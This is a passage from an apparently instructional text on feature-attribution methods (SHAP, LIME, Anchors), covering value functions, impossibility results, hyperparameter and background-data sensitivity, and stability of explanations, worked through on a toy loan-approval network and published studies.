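Here E is an average, x_S is the input's values for the features in S, and X is a random input. The interventional version keeps the values in S and copies the rest from background data, even if the combination is implausible. The conditional version averages only over inputs that share the values in S. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

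Suppose the example network receives a fourth feature, D, that always equals C, and the network ignores it. A, B and C are independent, and each holds for half of the applicants. For the applicant with all four features, the attributions are:

| Value function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

In the conditional version, learning D reveals C, so D raises the expected score by 0.35 when it is added first, and C then adds nothing. Since each comes first in half of the orders, they share the credit equally. The interventional version correctly shows that the network doesn't use D, while the conditional version wrongly suggests that it does. But the interventional value of zero is misleading if the question is whether D helps predict the score.

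The interventional version can also depend on the network's output for inputs that never occur. A second network with an extra term, 10 × C × (1 − D), gives every real applicant the same score as the first, because C and D never differ. But when C is present and D is absent, the interventional version sometimes pairs C = 1 with D = 0, where the extra term adds 10 points. Its attributions become 2.85 for C and −2.5 for D, while the conditional values stay at 0.175 each.

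Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but assumed the features were independent to make those averages easier to estimate, which in practice gives the interventional version. In 2020, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the interventional version is the correct definition. In their view, explaining a model means finding out what happens when someone changes its inputs. That person can change one input and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding facts always occur together.

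In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland extended KernelSHAP to estimate conditional distributions because they were concerned that assuming independence can give misleading explanations when features are strongly related. These estimates can introduce their own errors, since the true distribution of the absent features is usually unknown.

Sundararajan and Najmi showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) that the conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses, as it does with D. They favoured replacing absent features with the values of a single reference input, as in the first calculation with zeros. This avoids estimating a distribution, but someone still has to choose and justify the reference input.

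*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they describe how it uses its inputs, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also reflect relationships among the features. This seems right for the example. A lender checking whether a model uses a forbidden input needs interventional values, while a scientist looking for facts associated with a disease may need conditional values.

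### What the sum leaves out

Local accuracy guarantees what the attributions add up to, but an individual attribution may differ from the effect of changing that feature. With absent features set to 0, for example, A's attribution is 0.5, but switching A off lowers this applicant's score by 1.

The linear model 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.7C has the same SHAP values as the example network, but in the linear model, switching A off always lowers the score by 0.5. Someone who sees only the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 cannot tell which model produced them. If the lender raised the approval threshold to 1 and A were switched off, the network would score the applicant 0.7 and reject the loan, while the linear model would score the applicant 1.2 and approve it.

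Lundberg and colleagues proposed *SHAP interaction values* to separate the joint effects of features from their individual effects. For each pair of features, the method measures how much more they contribute together than separately, averages this over combinations of the other features, and splits the result between the pair. In the example network, A and B have a joint effect of 1 point and no individual effects, while C has an individual effect of 0.7. In the linear model, all the joint effects are zero, so these values distinguish the two models. However, a full table for n features has n² entries instead of n, and the method still divides an effect that requires three features among pairs.

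### Two networks with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a broader limit on attributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background data. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough that their behavior near the input can vary without constraining their behavior elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

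The zigzag network shows how the limit arises. Its only input is x, and at x = 0.3 its output is 0.8 and falling. If the background data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average output is 0.5, so x gets an attribution of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Shifting the zigzag about 0.0004 to the right, and wrapping the end round to the beginning, changes neither the output at x = 0.3 nor the average, so x gets the same attribution. But the output at x = 0.3 is now rising as steeply as it fell before.

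Suppose someone has to decide from the attribution alone whether raising x slightly would raise the output. We can judge the person's rule by how often it says "yes" for networks whose output rises and how often it says "no" for networks whose output falls. A person who ignores the attribution and says "yes" 70 per cent of the time will be right in 70 per cent of the rising cases and 30 per cent of the falling ones. These two rates add up to 100 per cent however often the person guesses "yes".

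"No better than random guessing" means that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total than guessing across all the models in the class. The two zigzag networks have identical attributions, so any rule must give the same answer for both, or the same probability of each answer. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this reasoning to other tasks, such as finding changes that would reverse an unwanted decision.

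This worst-case result shows that completeness and linearity are not enough to justify a conclusion about what happens when an input changes. A user would also need further knowledge of the model or a direct test. The result does not show that SHAP does no better than random guessing on every network, or even on most trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. For the original zigzag, one extra query at x = 0.3001 returns about 0.698, so the output has fallen. For the loan applicant, switching A off and running the network again shows whether the approval depends on A. Each of these questions takes one query, but a question about many possible changes takes more.

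### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent. One of their examples is a model with three yes/no features, here called P, Q and R. It outputs Q when P is 1 and R when P is 0. For P = 1, Q = 0 and R = 1, the output is 0. As long as P and Q keep their values, changing R cannot change the output.

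Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *irrelevant* to a prediction if no minimal sufficient set contains it. Here the only such set is P and Q, so R is irrelevant. Yet if all eight inputs are equally likely, SHAP still attributes 0.125 to R, along with −0.25 to P and −0.375 to Q. R's attribution is positive because adding R before P always raises the average output.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. If all three features are 1, the output is 1, and P and Q together form a minimal sufficient set, so P is relevant. But P raises the average output when it joins after Q alone, lowers it by the same amount when it joins after R alone, and leaves it unchanged in the other orders, so its Shapley value is zero.

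*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an even simpler case with a numerical output. The model returns 1 whenever P is 1. If P is 0, it returns 1.5 when Q is 1 and −0.5 when Q is 0. When P and Q are both 1, P alone guarantees the output, yet SHAP gives P a score of 0 and Q a score of 0.25. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), by the same three researchers, constructs continuous models with the same problem, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

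These examples are consistent with the uniqueness theorem, but they contradict a common interpretation of Shapley values. A feature is guaranteed a value of zero only if it contributes nothing to any combination, and R contributes when P is absent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes earlier work claiming that features with no influence on the prediction get a value of zero, and argues that users may wrongly think an irrelevant feature could help change the prediction.

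That criticism depends partly on what "influence" means. In the first example, changing P from 1 to 0 would raise the output to 1, but only because R is 1. R therefore matters to someone who wants to know which changes would raise the output, even though changing R is never necessary. Its positive attribution is misleading about what determines the current output, but it describes part of the model's behaviour at other inputs.

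### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the value function is at fault, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. In their main replacement, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. A feature then gets a Shapley value of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

For the approved applicant, the minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}, so the new value function gives 2/3 to C and 1/6 each to A and B. These values are shares of responsibility for guaranteeing the approval, so they add up to 1 instead of the score. They also stay the same if the score changes without changing any decision. This is useful when class labels have no natural numerical values, but it loses information when the size of the output matters. For a numerical output, the user has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

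Checking sufficiency takes a lot of computation. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new values is NP-hard even for some types of logical circuit whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. They also propose a faster version that runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model, which outputs 1 if the prediction is the same as for the original input and 0 otherwise.

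They tested the less computationally demanding version on six small decision trees with more than two classes and counted the inputs where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. Ordinary SHAP produced 43 such cases among 112 inputs, and the modified model produced none. But the change does not help when the model has only two outputs. In the example where R gets 0.125, it only reverses the signs, so R gets −0.125.

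For larger models, the 2026 paper describes nuSHAP, a program that checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with those of ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that measures agreement mainly among the top few features. The average score was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data, which has few features, and 0.0 for a neural network on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, but only the digits result supports this, since agreement on the iris data was high.

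Low agreement shows that the choice of value function affects the ranking, but not which ranking is more useful. The sample also limits what nuSHAP can establish, because nuSHAP counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. If no other sampled input has those values, the set automatically counts as sufficient, which can easily happen with images that have hundreds of pixels. A high attribution may then reflect a gap in the sample rather than the network's behavior.

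## Choosing the hyperparameters

The sample that nuSHAP draws is one of many settings a user has to choose before a method can explain a prediction. Some settings affect only how precisely the method estimates its answer. With more queries, for example, the results of LIME and KernelSHAP get closer to a fixed value, and the only drawback is the extra computation. Other settings, such as LIME's kernel width and SHAP's background data, change that value because they change what the method estimates about the prediction.

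### Six explanations of one approval

The table gives two explanations from each method for the applicant with A = B = C = 1. The network is the same throughout.

| Method | Setting | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Kernel width 2 | C 0.70, A 0.56, B 0.56 |
| LIME | Kernel width 0.75 | A 0.86, B 0.86, C 0.70 |
| SHAP | Absent features set to 0 | C 0.70, A 0.50, B 0.50 |
| SHAP | Background of all eight applicants | A 0.375, B 0.375, C 0.35 |
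| Anchors | A and B each hold in 50% of altered inputs | If C, then approve |
| Anchors | A and B each hold in 80% of altered inputs | If A and B, then approve |

LIME and SHAP can rank C first or last, and Anchors can give C as the whole explanation or leave it out. With only eight applicants, every result can be calculated exactly, so none of this variation is sampling error.

A narrower kernel puts more weight on inputs close to the original, where B usually holds, so LIME's coefficient for A rises. It exceeds C's coefficient, which stays at 0.70, once the width falls below about 1.09. The surrogate also fits better at the narrower width, with a weighted R² of 0.94 instead of 0.82.

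Both anchors have a precision of 1, so the search chooses the one with more coverage. C holds in half of the altered inputs in both rows. A and B both hold in 25 per cent of them in the first row and 64 per cent in the second.

Larger experiments show similar effects. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal and colleagues report that changing one hyperparameter can radically change the results of many attribution methods, along with the accuracy scores that researchers use to compare them. They propose sensitivity to hyperparameters as a further measure of quality. Low sensitivity alone is not enough, since a method that gave every input the same explanation would not be sensitive to hyperparameters at all.

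### Random seeds and the number of queries

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors usually query the network on a random sample, so two runs with the same settings can give different explanations. Amoukou and Brunel cite Zhang and colleagues (2019) and Visani and colleagues (2020), who both observed this when they repeated LIME on the same model and input.

For the example network, if LIME draws n altered inputs at random and uses a kernel width of 2, the standard error of A's coefficient is about 0.5/√n. That is 0.05 for 100 inputs and 0.007 for 5,000, and halving the error takes four times as many queries.

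Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measures how much an attribution changes between runs that differ only in their random seed, and uses this *noise floor* to decide whether a change in an explanation is meaningful. Patel trained a random forest to predict from census records whether a person earns over $50,000, then explained its prediction for each of 120 people several times. LIME used 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, and KernelSHAP used 1,500 combinations of features.

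| Difference between two runs (median) | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Change in age's share of the total attribution | 0.44 percentage points | 0.09 percentage points |
| Rank correlation of all 12 features | 0.944 | 0.997 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that both runs ranked every feature in the same order. The top three features were typically the same in both runs, so the noise mostly affected the exact numbers and the lower ranks. The model was not a neural network, and the figures apply only to these sample sizes.

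KernelSHAP's running time depends on the number of feature combinations it tries and the number of background rows, because it averages over the background data for every combination. Patel used 40 background rows, which required 60,000 model evaluations per explanation. With 12 features there are only 4,096 combinations, so trying all of them would have taken less than three times as long.

The SHAP software can also drop features before it fits the regression. Patel turned this option off because it can give features an attribution of exactly zero and stop the attributions from adding up to the prediction. A user who finds many exact zeros should check this setting before concluding that the features have no effect.

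In *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) tested LIME on neural networks with samples of 100 to 800 altered images, running it five times per image. Larger samples made the five explanations more alike and improved the surrogate's fit on the altered images. But the fit at the original image hardly changed, so a surrogate that matches the network there may still come from too small a sample.

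### LIME's kernel width

With a narrow kernel, LIME's coefficients describe the effects of single changes to the input, while with a very wide one they describe average effects over all the altered inputs. Someone who wants to know what a single change would do therefore has a reason to choose a narrow kernel.

LIME can fail if the kernel is too narrow. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's classification of a wine at three kernel widths. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight fell on the original input, and a single point cannot determine a slope. Widths of 0.75 and 100 gave some nonzero coefficients, but ranked the features differently from each other.

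The same thing happens in the example network at a width of 0.3, where an applicant with one feature switched off has a weight of only 0.000015. The software's mild penalty on large coefficients then outweighs the data. If the penalty has a strength of 1 and 5,000 altered inputs are spread evenly over the eight applicants, the coefficients are 0.009, 0.009 and 0.006 instead of roughly 1, 1 and 0.7, which are the drops in score when each feature alone is switched off. So when all the coefficients are close to zero, the cause may be a kernel that is too narrow rather than unimportant features.

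A kernel width that works for three features can be too narrow to be useful for 20. Suppose there are 20 features and LIME switches each one off half the time, so about ten are off in a typical altered input. At a width of 2, a sample of 5,000 altered inputs is equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones. At a width of 1 it is equivalent to about 100, and at 0.75 to fewer than two.

Studies disagree about whether a wider kernel makes LIME more stable between runs. According to Gaudel and colleagues, Visani and colleagues found that it does and used this finding to develop OptiLIME, which looks for the width that best balances fit and stability. Sevillano-García and colleagues found the opposite for images at widths from 2 to 8.

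The likely reason is that Sevillano-García and colleagues generated the altered inputs differently. Standard LIME draws them without regard to the width and then gives the distant ones less weight, so most of the sample is wasted when the kernel is narrow. Their method uses the width to set how many patches to remove from each image, which by their formula averages about 1.5 at a width of 2 and 7.5 at a width of 8. This wastes few queries when the kernel is narrow and produces more varied images when it is wide. Advice about the width therefore applies only to software that samples in the same way.

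Gaudel and colleagues' own method, s-LIME, also generates altered inputs close to the original instead of reweighting distant ones. It does this by letting features take intermediate values, such as a patch partly faded to black. As the width shrinks, s-LIME's coefficients approach the slopes of the model at the input. For a small neural network trained on diabetes data, the average R² at the best width was 0.97 with s-LIME and 0.72 with LIME. s-LIME does not work for text, because a word cannot be half present. It also returns only zeros for a decision tree at narrow widths, because a tree's output is flat almost everywhere.

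One width may not suit every input. For three inputs to ResNet, a deep neural network, Gaudel and colleagues found that R² was highest at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. They recommend R² as a guide to choosing the width. On models whose important features they knew, explanations made at the widths with the highest R² also recovered those features well.

But we cannot use R² to choose which question the explanation should answer. In the example network, R² keeps rising as the kernel narrows, so always choosing the highest value would give the effects of single changes, even when the averages over all applicants were more relevant.

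A moderate change in kernel width can also affect LIME's explanations. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width for a random forest trained on German credit data with 1,000 rows and 20 columns, 20 per cent of LIME's coefficients changed sign. They did not compare this with two runs at the same width, so some of the changes may be sampling noise. A coefficient that changes sign in this way is weak evidence about whether a feature helped or harmed an application.

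### The number of features, the bins and the patches

A larger K lets LIME include more features, which improves the fit but makes the explanation longer. If K is too small, the kernel width can affect which important features LIME omits. With K = 2, LIME omits A or B from the explanation of the example network at a kernel width of 2, but omits C at a width of 0.75. At the smaller width, R² rises from 0.70 to 0.94 when K increases to 3. A large rise in R² when K increases by one is a sign that the shorter explanation omitted an important feature.

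For numerical columns, the user also chooses the bins. Narrow bins allow more specific statements, such as "income is between 20,000 and 22,000", but fewer altered inputs fall into each one. Of 5,000 altered inputs, about 1,250 share the original's bin for a column with four equally full bins, and about 500 do with ten. Even with unlimited queries, the number of bins can change the coefficient, as in the earlier example, where adding a fifth bin changed it from 10 to 0. If adding one bin changes the coefficient a lot, the result depends on where the boundaries lie.

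When LIME's internal binning is off, the coefficients are slopes, which describe how the prediction changes as a feature's value rises. Patel found that the median R² was 0.545 without binning and 0.623 with it. But the binned explanation is about whether a person's age falls in a certain range, so it may be less useful to someone who wants to know the effect of being a year older.

For images, the user chooses how to divide the picture into patches. Smaller patches can locate the important details more precisely. When Sevillano-García and colleagues used more patches, the surrogate fitted the network better close to the original image, but the explanations varied more between runs. They also removed patches until the surrogate predicted a different class, then compared its output with the network's. On this test, more patches made the surrogate less accurate.

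Small patches can also hide an object by splitting it, as with Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector. A large patch may contain both a dog and the grass it is standing on. If the explanation highlights that patch, the user needs a finer division to tell which of the two mattered.

### SHAP's background data

SHAP's background data determine what the input is compared with. The table shows the interventional values for the same approved applicant, computed with four different background datasets. The last column is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score over the background data.

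| Background | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with no features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| The three refused applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| All eight applicants | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| The five approved applicants | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

To explain why this applicant succeeded where others failed, one would compare the applicant with those who were refused. C then ranks first, because none of them has it. Among the approved applicants, four out of five have C, so it does little to explain why this applicant's score is higher than theirs. If everyone in the background had all three features, every attribution would be zero.

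Sarpong and Commey argue that such dependence is a fault only if a researcher fails to state the background or presents one result as the only correct one. This is reasonable, because the table's rows are answers to different questions. But they assume that readers understand what the comparison means, and an applicant who receives only the three numbers will not.

The number of background rows mainly affects precision. Suppose the user wants to compare the applicant with all eight kinds equally but draws only 40 rows at random. C's attribution then has a standard error of 0.055, and its true value is only 0.025 below A's, so C would come out above A in roughly 40 per cent of draws. With 1,000 rows, this would happen in about 7 per cent of draws. Patel's noise floor excludes this variation because every run used the same 40 background rows.

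Some software summarises the background data by averaging similar rows, which reduces the number of queries. Patel used real rows because the data stored occupations as numerical codes. The average of two codes is not an occupation, and the model would have treated such a row as a person with no occupation. For photographs, Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero background almost always wrong and suggest a blurred or average image instead.

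### The settings of an anchor search

The 2018 Anchors paper did not analyze how sensitive the results are to the settings, leaving that to future work. We can calculate some of the settings' effects for the example network.

The precision threshold τ sets how many exceptions a rule may have. If A, B and C each hold in half of the altered inputs, the anchor is C for any threshold above 0.75. At τ = 0.7, the rules "A" and "B" also pass, with the same coverage as C, so the search could return any of the three. At τ = 0.6, a rule with no conditions passes, because the network approves 62.5 per cent of all the altered applicants. Higher thresholds give more reliable rules, but they often cover fewer inputs and take longer to confirm. Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99, for example, increases the minimum number of queries for a single test from 59 to 299.

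Reducing δ, the permitted chance of overestimating a rule's precision, requires fewer extra queries than raising τ. At τ = 0.95, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum from 59 queries to 90. But a small δ does not help if the altered inputs are unrealistic.

The tolerance ε and the beam width affect which rules the search extends. With a large ε, the search may keep a rule clearly worse than the best one. In the example, if the beam holds one rule and ε is 0.3, the search may keep A, with a precision of 0.75, instead of C, with a precision of 1. It would then add a second condition and return a rule that covers half as many applicants as C. A wider beam makes this less likely because the search keeps several candidates, but it needs more queries. If a wider beam or smaller ε gives a shorter rule with as much precision, the original beam was too narrow or the original ε too large.

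The perturbation distribution can change the anchor even when the search is error-free. In the example, raising the shares of altered inputs with A and with B to 80 per cent each changes the anchor from C to "A and B". At 92 per cent, A alone is enough, with a precision of 0.96. At 96 per cent, the anchor has no conditions, because the network approves 96 per cent of the altered applicants. Alibi, a software library based on the code of Ribeiro and colleagues, can also return an empty anchor, which is typical of very unbalanced datasets, according to its documentation. An empty anchor means that changing the input rarely changes the prediction under this distribution, not that the features never matter.

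For text, the library can replace words with suggestions from a language model instead of similar words or the token "UNK". Language models produce more natural sentences, especially if they fill in the words one at a time, but take much longer. The temperature setting controls how often the library picks less likely words. At a low temperature, the altered sentences may stay so close to the original that a rule passes without much of a test. A user can detect this by reading some of the altered sentences.

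The library also divides numerical columns into bins. If the network's output changes within a bin, there may be no rule that reaches τ. The library then returns the failed rule with the highest coverage, so users need to check the reported precision before calling the result an anchor. The library also provides examples where the rule holds but the prediction changes, which can show what kinds of exceptions the rule has.

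### Preparing the data before the model receives it

Sometimes the important choice is how to prepare the data before the explanation method runs. Hwang and colleagues (2025), whose work Patel builds on, showed that ordinary steps such as grouping ages into ranges can substantially change SHAP's feature importance.

Patel tested this with SHAP and LIME by replacing each person's age with the midpoint of a range before passing it to the random forest, which stayed the same. Patel tried six versions, using three, five or ten ranges with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. In the coarsest version, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2.

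The median change in SHAP's attribution for age was 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across all six versions. The median change in LIME's attribution exceeded its noise floor in only two. This does not show that LIME is more reliable, because its noise floor was much higher and could have hidden similar changes.

The rankings barely changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 between the original and new explanations in every version. The top three features typically stayed the same, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Someone who wanted only a list of the most important features would have noticed almost no difference, but comparing the size of age's attribution with that of another feature could have led to a different conclusion.

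Patel points out that grouping the ages also changes the input the forest receives. For KernelSHAP, grouping is the same as explaining the original forest for a person of a different age, with the background ages changed too. The experiment therefore does not isolate an error in the explanation method. It used one column of one dataset, so the figures may not apply to neural networks or to other features.

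### Testing and reporting the settings

The noise floor gives users a way to test their own settings:

1. Decide what the explanation should compare, and choose the interpretable features, the background data and the perturbation distribution accordingly.
2. Run the method with about ten different seeds and calculate how much each attribution differs between every pair of runs. The difference that 95 per cent of pairs stay below can serve as the noise floor. For SHAP, redraw the background rows as well if they are a random sample.
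3. If the noise floor is too high for the intended use, increase the number of queries and repeat the second step.
4. Change one setting at a time over a range of plausible values. Keep the seeds the same where possible, so that the setting causes the difference.
5. Compare each change with the noise floor. If a plausible setting reverses the conclusion, report both results.

Suppose LIME explains the example network with 100 altered inputs at a width of 2. The noise floor for A's coefficient is then about 0.14. Increasing the width to 3 lowers the coefficient by only 0.03, which is too small a change to detect reliably by comparing two separate runs. Decreasing the width to 0.75 raises the coefficient by 0.29, which is well above the floor. With 5,000 altered inputs, the floor is about 0.02, so both changes are detectable.

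For anchors, the user can count how often each rule appears across the seeds and compare the precision and coverage of the most common ones. Two different rules may both be correct, as "C" and "A and B" are in the example.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The table applies it to the SHAP values of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.35.

| Item | Report for the example network |
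|---|---|
| Model and output | The example network; its score for A = B = C = 1, not its decision |
| Features and display | Three yes/no features; attributions keep their signs |
| Baseline | All eight applicants, equally weighted |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Sampling design | All eight combinations of known features |
| Axioms | Local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry |
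| Approximation and seeds | Exact calculation; no seed |
| Sanity check | Swapping the roles of A and C in the network swaps their attributions |
| Fidelity or stability | The surrogate is off by 0.125 when only one of A and B is known; repeated runs agree |
| Known failure modes | The values do not show that A and B work only together |

For a larger network, the seventh item would include the number of queries, the seeds and the variation between runs. The checklist is a proposal that has not become an accepted standard, and it was designed for methods that assign a number to each feature. A report on an anchor would need τ, δ, ε, the beam width, any bins and the rule for generating altered inputs, along with the estimated precision and coverage.

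## Checking whether similar inputs get similar explanations

Once the settings are fixed, a user can change the input slightly and see whether the explanation stays roughly the same. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis from a model. A doctor would expect the model's reasons to be similar too. If one patient's explanation put age first and the other's left it out, the doctor would not know which to believe.

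Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a *local Lipschitz estimate*:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for x, the bars stand for straight-line distance, and the maximum runs over every input x′ within a small distance of x. The result is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input. If moving x by 0.1 changes one attribution by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio is 5. Categorical data has no small steps, so there the maximum runs only over similar inputs in the test data.

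The estimate has no natural threshold for passing, because it depends on the scale of the attributions and on what they measure. Multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the estimate by ten. The earlier linear model adds 3 points per unit of a column. LIME without bins gives that column a slope of 3 everywhere, so its estimate is 0. SHAP's attribution rises by 3 with each unit, so its estimate is 3, although both explanations are correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods, but even a comparison can mislead when the attributions measure different things.

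### Measurements since 2018

For each test input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the neighbour with the largest ratio, moving each feature by at most 0.1. Every neighbour needed a new explanation, so they allowed only 40 tries for LIME and SHAP and may have missed a larger ratio. Both methods were stable on a linear classifier, but on a two-layer neural network their explanations differed considerably between some neighbours. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed a network's predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically.

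Gradient-based methods were usually more stable. In one exception, two photographs of a bull mastiff looked the same, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps looked very different.

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with DeepLIFT, which works backwards through a network's layers from the output to the inputs. They trained a neural network on each of five tabular datasets and made 100 neighbours for each test input. To make a neighbour, they moved each number about 5 per cent of the way towards a typical data point nearby and gave each category a 5 per cent chance of switching to that point's category. They discarded neighbours whose predicted class differed from the original input's. The table shows the average rank correlation between an input's attributions and those of its neighbours.

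| Data | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

The cause of this large gap is unclear. Sampling noise could affect LIME and SHAP but not DeepLIFT, which draws no random samples, and the paper does not report how many samples LIME and SHAP used. In Patel's repeated runs on the same census data, each of the two methods ranked a given input's features in almost the same order every time. Patel's model was a random forest, but noise of that size would be far too small to explain scores of 0.18 and 0.14. Switched categories are not enough to explain those scores either, because at most about 30 per cent of the census neighbours differ in any of the seven categories. The scores are also preliminary results from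 a workshop paper.

Other studies rank LIME and SHAP the other way round. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) used a different measure and found SHAP generally more stable than LIME on random forests and support vector machines. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used the local Lipschitz measure and also found SHAP more stable, on two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Because the studies used different models, neighbours and measures, none of them establishes a general ranking.

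### Two neighbours on either side of a bend

Neighbouring inputs can get different explanations because the network itself responds differently to small changes around each one. Suppose we drop C from the example network and let A and B take any value, so that f = ReLU(A + B − 1). The inputs (0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.51) have almost equal scores, 0 and 0.01. A small rise in A or B adds nothing to the score at the first input and adds its full amount at the second, so the slopes are 0 and 1.

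Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version of LIME that suits this case. It uses no bins, draws altered inputs from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the original, and weights them all equally. They proved that, with enough samples, each coefficient equals the network's average slope over the distribution. Here the slope for both A and B is 1 when A + B exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, so they get the same coefficient, which is the share of altered inputs for which A + B exceeds 1.

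| Standard deviation of the samples | Coefficient at (0.50, 0.49) | Coefficient at (0.50, 0.51) | Change in explanation per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.8 |

A reviewer who used the last column to judge quality would reject the first row and accept the last, although the network is the same in both. The narrow fit is unstable because it correctly captures the change in slope. The wide fit is stable because about half its samples fall on each side of the bend, whichever input it explains, but its slope is wrong on both sides. If A rises by 0.005, the first score stays at 0 and the second rises by 0.005, but the wide fit predicts a rise of about 0.0025 in both cases.

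SHAP also gives these neighbours similar explanations, but for a different reason. It divides up the score, which hardly changes between the two inputs. With absent features set to 0, the attributions are 0 and 0 at the first input and 0.005 and 0.005 at the second. A user who saw only these values would not know about the bend between the inputs.

### Noise and bin edges

Sampling noise can also make neighbours' explanations differ. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 5,000 altered inputs, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.012 in A's coefficient. The real difference between the neighbours is 0.011, so one run on each is not enough to detect it reliably.

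Dividing by a small distance magnifies the noise. If two runs differ by 0.01 in one coefficient and the inputs are 0.001 apart, noise alone produces a ratio of 10. Searching for the worst neighbour adds to the problem because it tends to pick the run with the most noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention fixing the random seed, so some of the instability they found may be noise. Later papers also combine the effects of changing the input and changing the seed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because each run generates new altered inputs, and *ABLE* (2025) defines stability as resistance to both small changes in the input and a change of seed.

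A third cause is a setting that affects the two inputs differently, such as LIME's default bins for tables. Suppose the values of A and B are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each column has four equal bins, and all altered inputs have the same weight. B's coefficient is then the average score when B is in the same bin as the input's value, minus the average score when B is in any other bin.

| Pair of inputs | Slopes of the network | LIME's coefficient for B |
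|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.39) and (0.60, 0.41) | 0 and 1 | −0.125 and −0.125 |
| (0.90, 0.49) and (0.90, 0.51) | 1 and 1 | −0.125 and 0.042 |

The first pair lies on opposite sides of the bend, but both inputs fall in the same bins, so LIME gives them identical explanations. The second pair lies on the same side, yet B's coefficient changes sign because a bin edge at 0.50 separates the inputs. Moving them closer together would not reduce this jump as long as the edge stayed between them, so the ratio rises from about 8 at a distance of 0.02 to about 83 at 0.002.

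With its default settings, LIME gives inputs in the same bins the same explanation, apart from noise. Any other difference between the explanations of neighbouring inputs must come from a bin edge between them or a changed category. A perfect stability score over a small neighbourhood may therefore show only that no bin edge passes through it.

Images can have the same problem, because slight noise can change how the software divides a picture into patches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's particular sensitivity on the digits to its use of patches. Limiting the number of features can also make explanations change abruptly. With K = 2, a tiny change could break the tie between A and B in LIME's explanation of the example network.

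### Finding the cause

Three checks can separate these causes:

1. Explain both inputs with the same random draws, so that LIME makes the same changes to each of them and KernelSHAP uses the same combinations of features and background rows. Repeat this with about ten seeds. If the difference between the two explanations varies from seed to seed around zero, it is noise.
2. Give both inputs the same bins, patches and selected features, and explain them again. If the difference disappears, the setting contributed to it.
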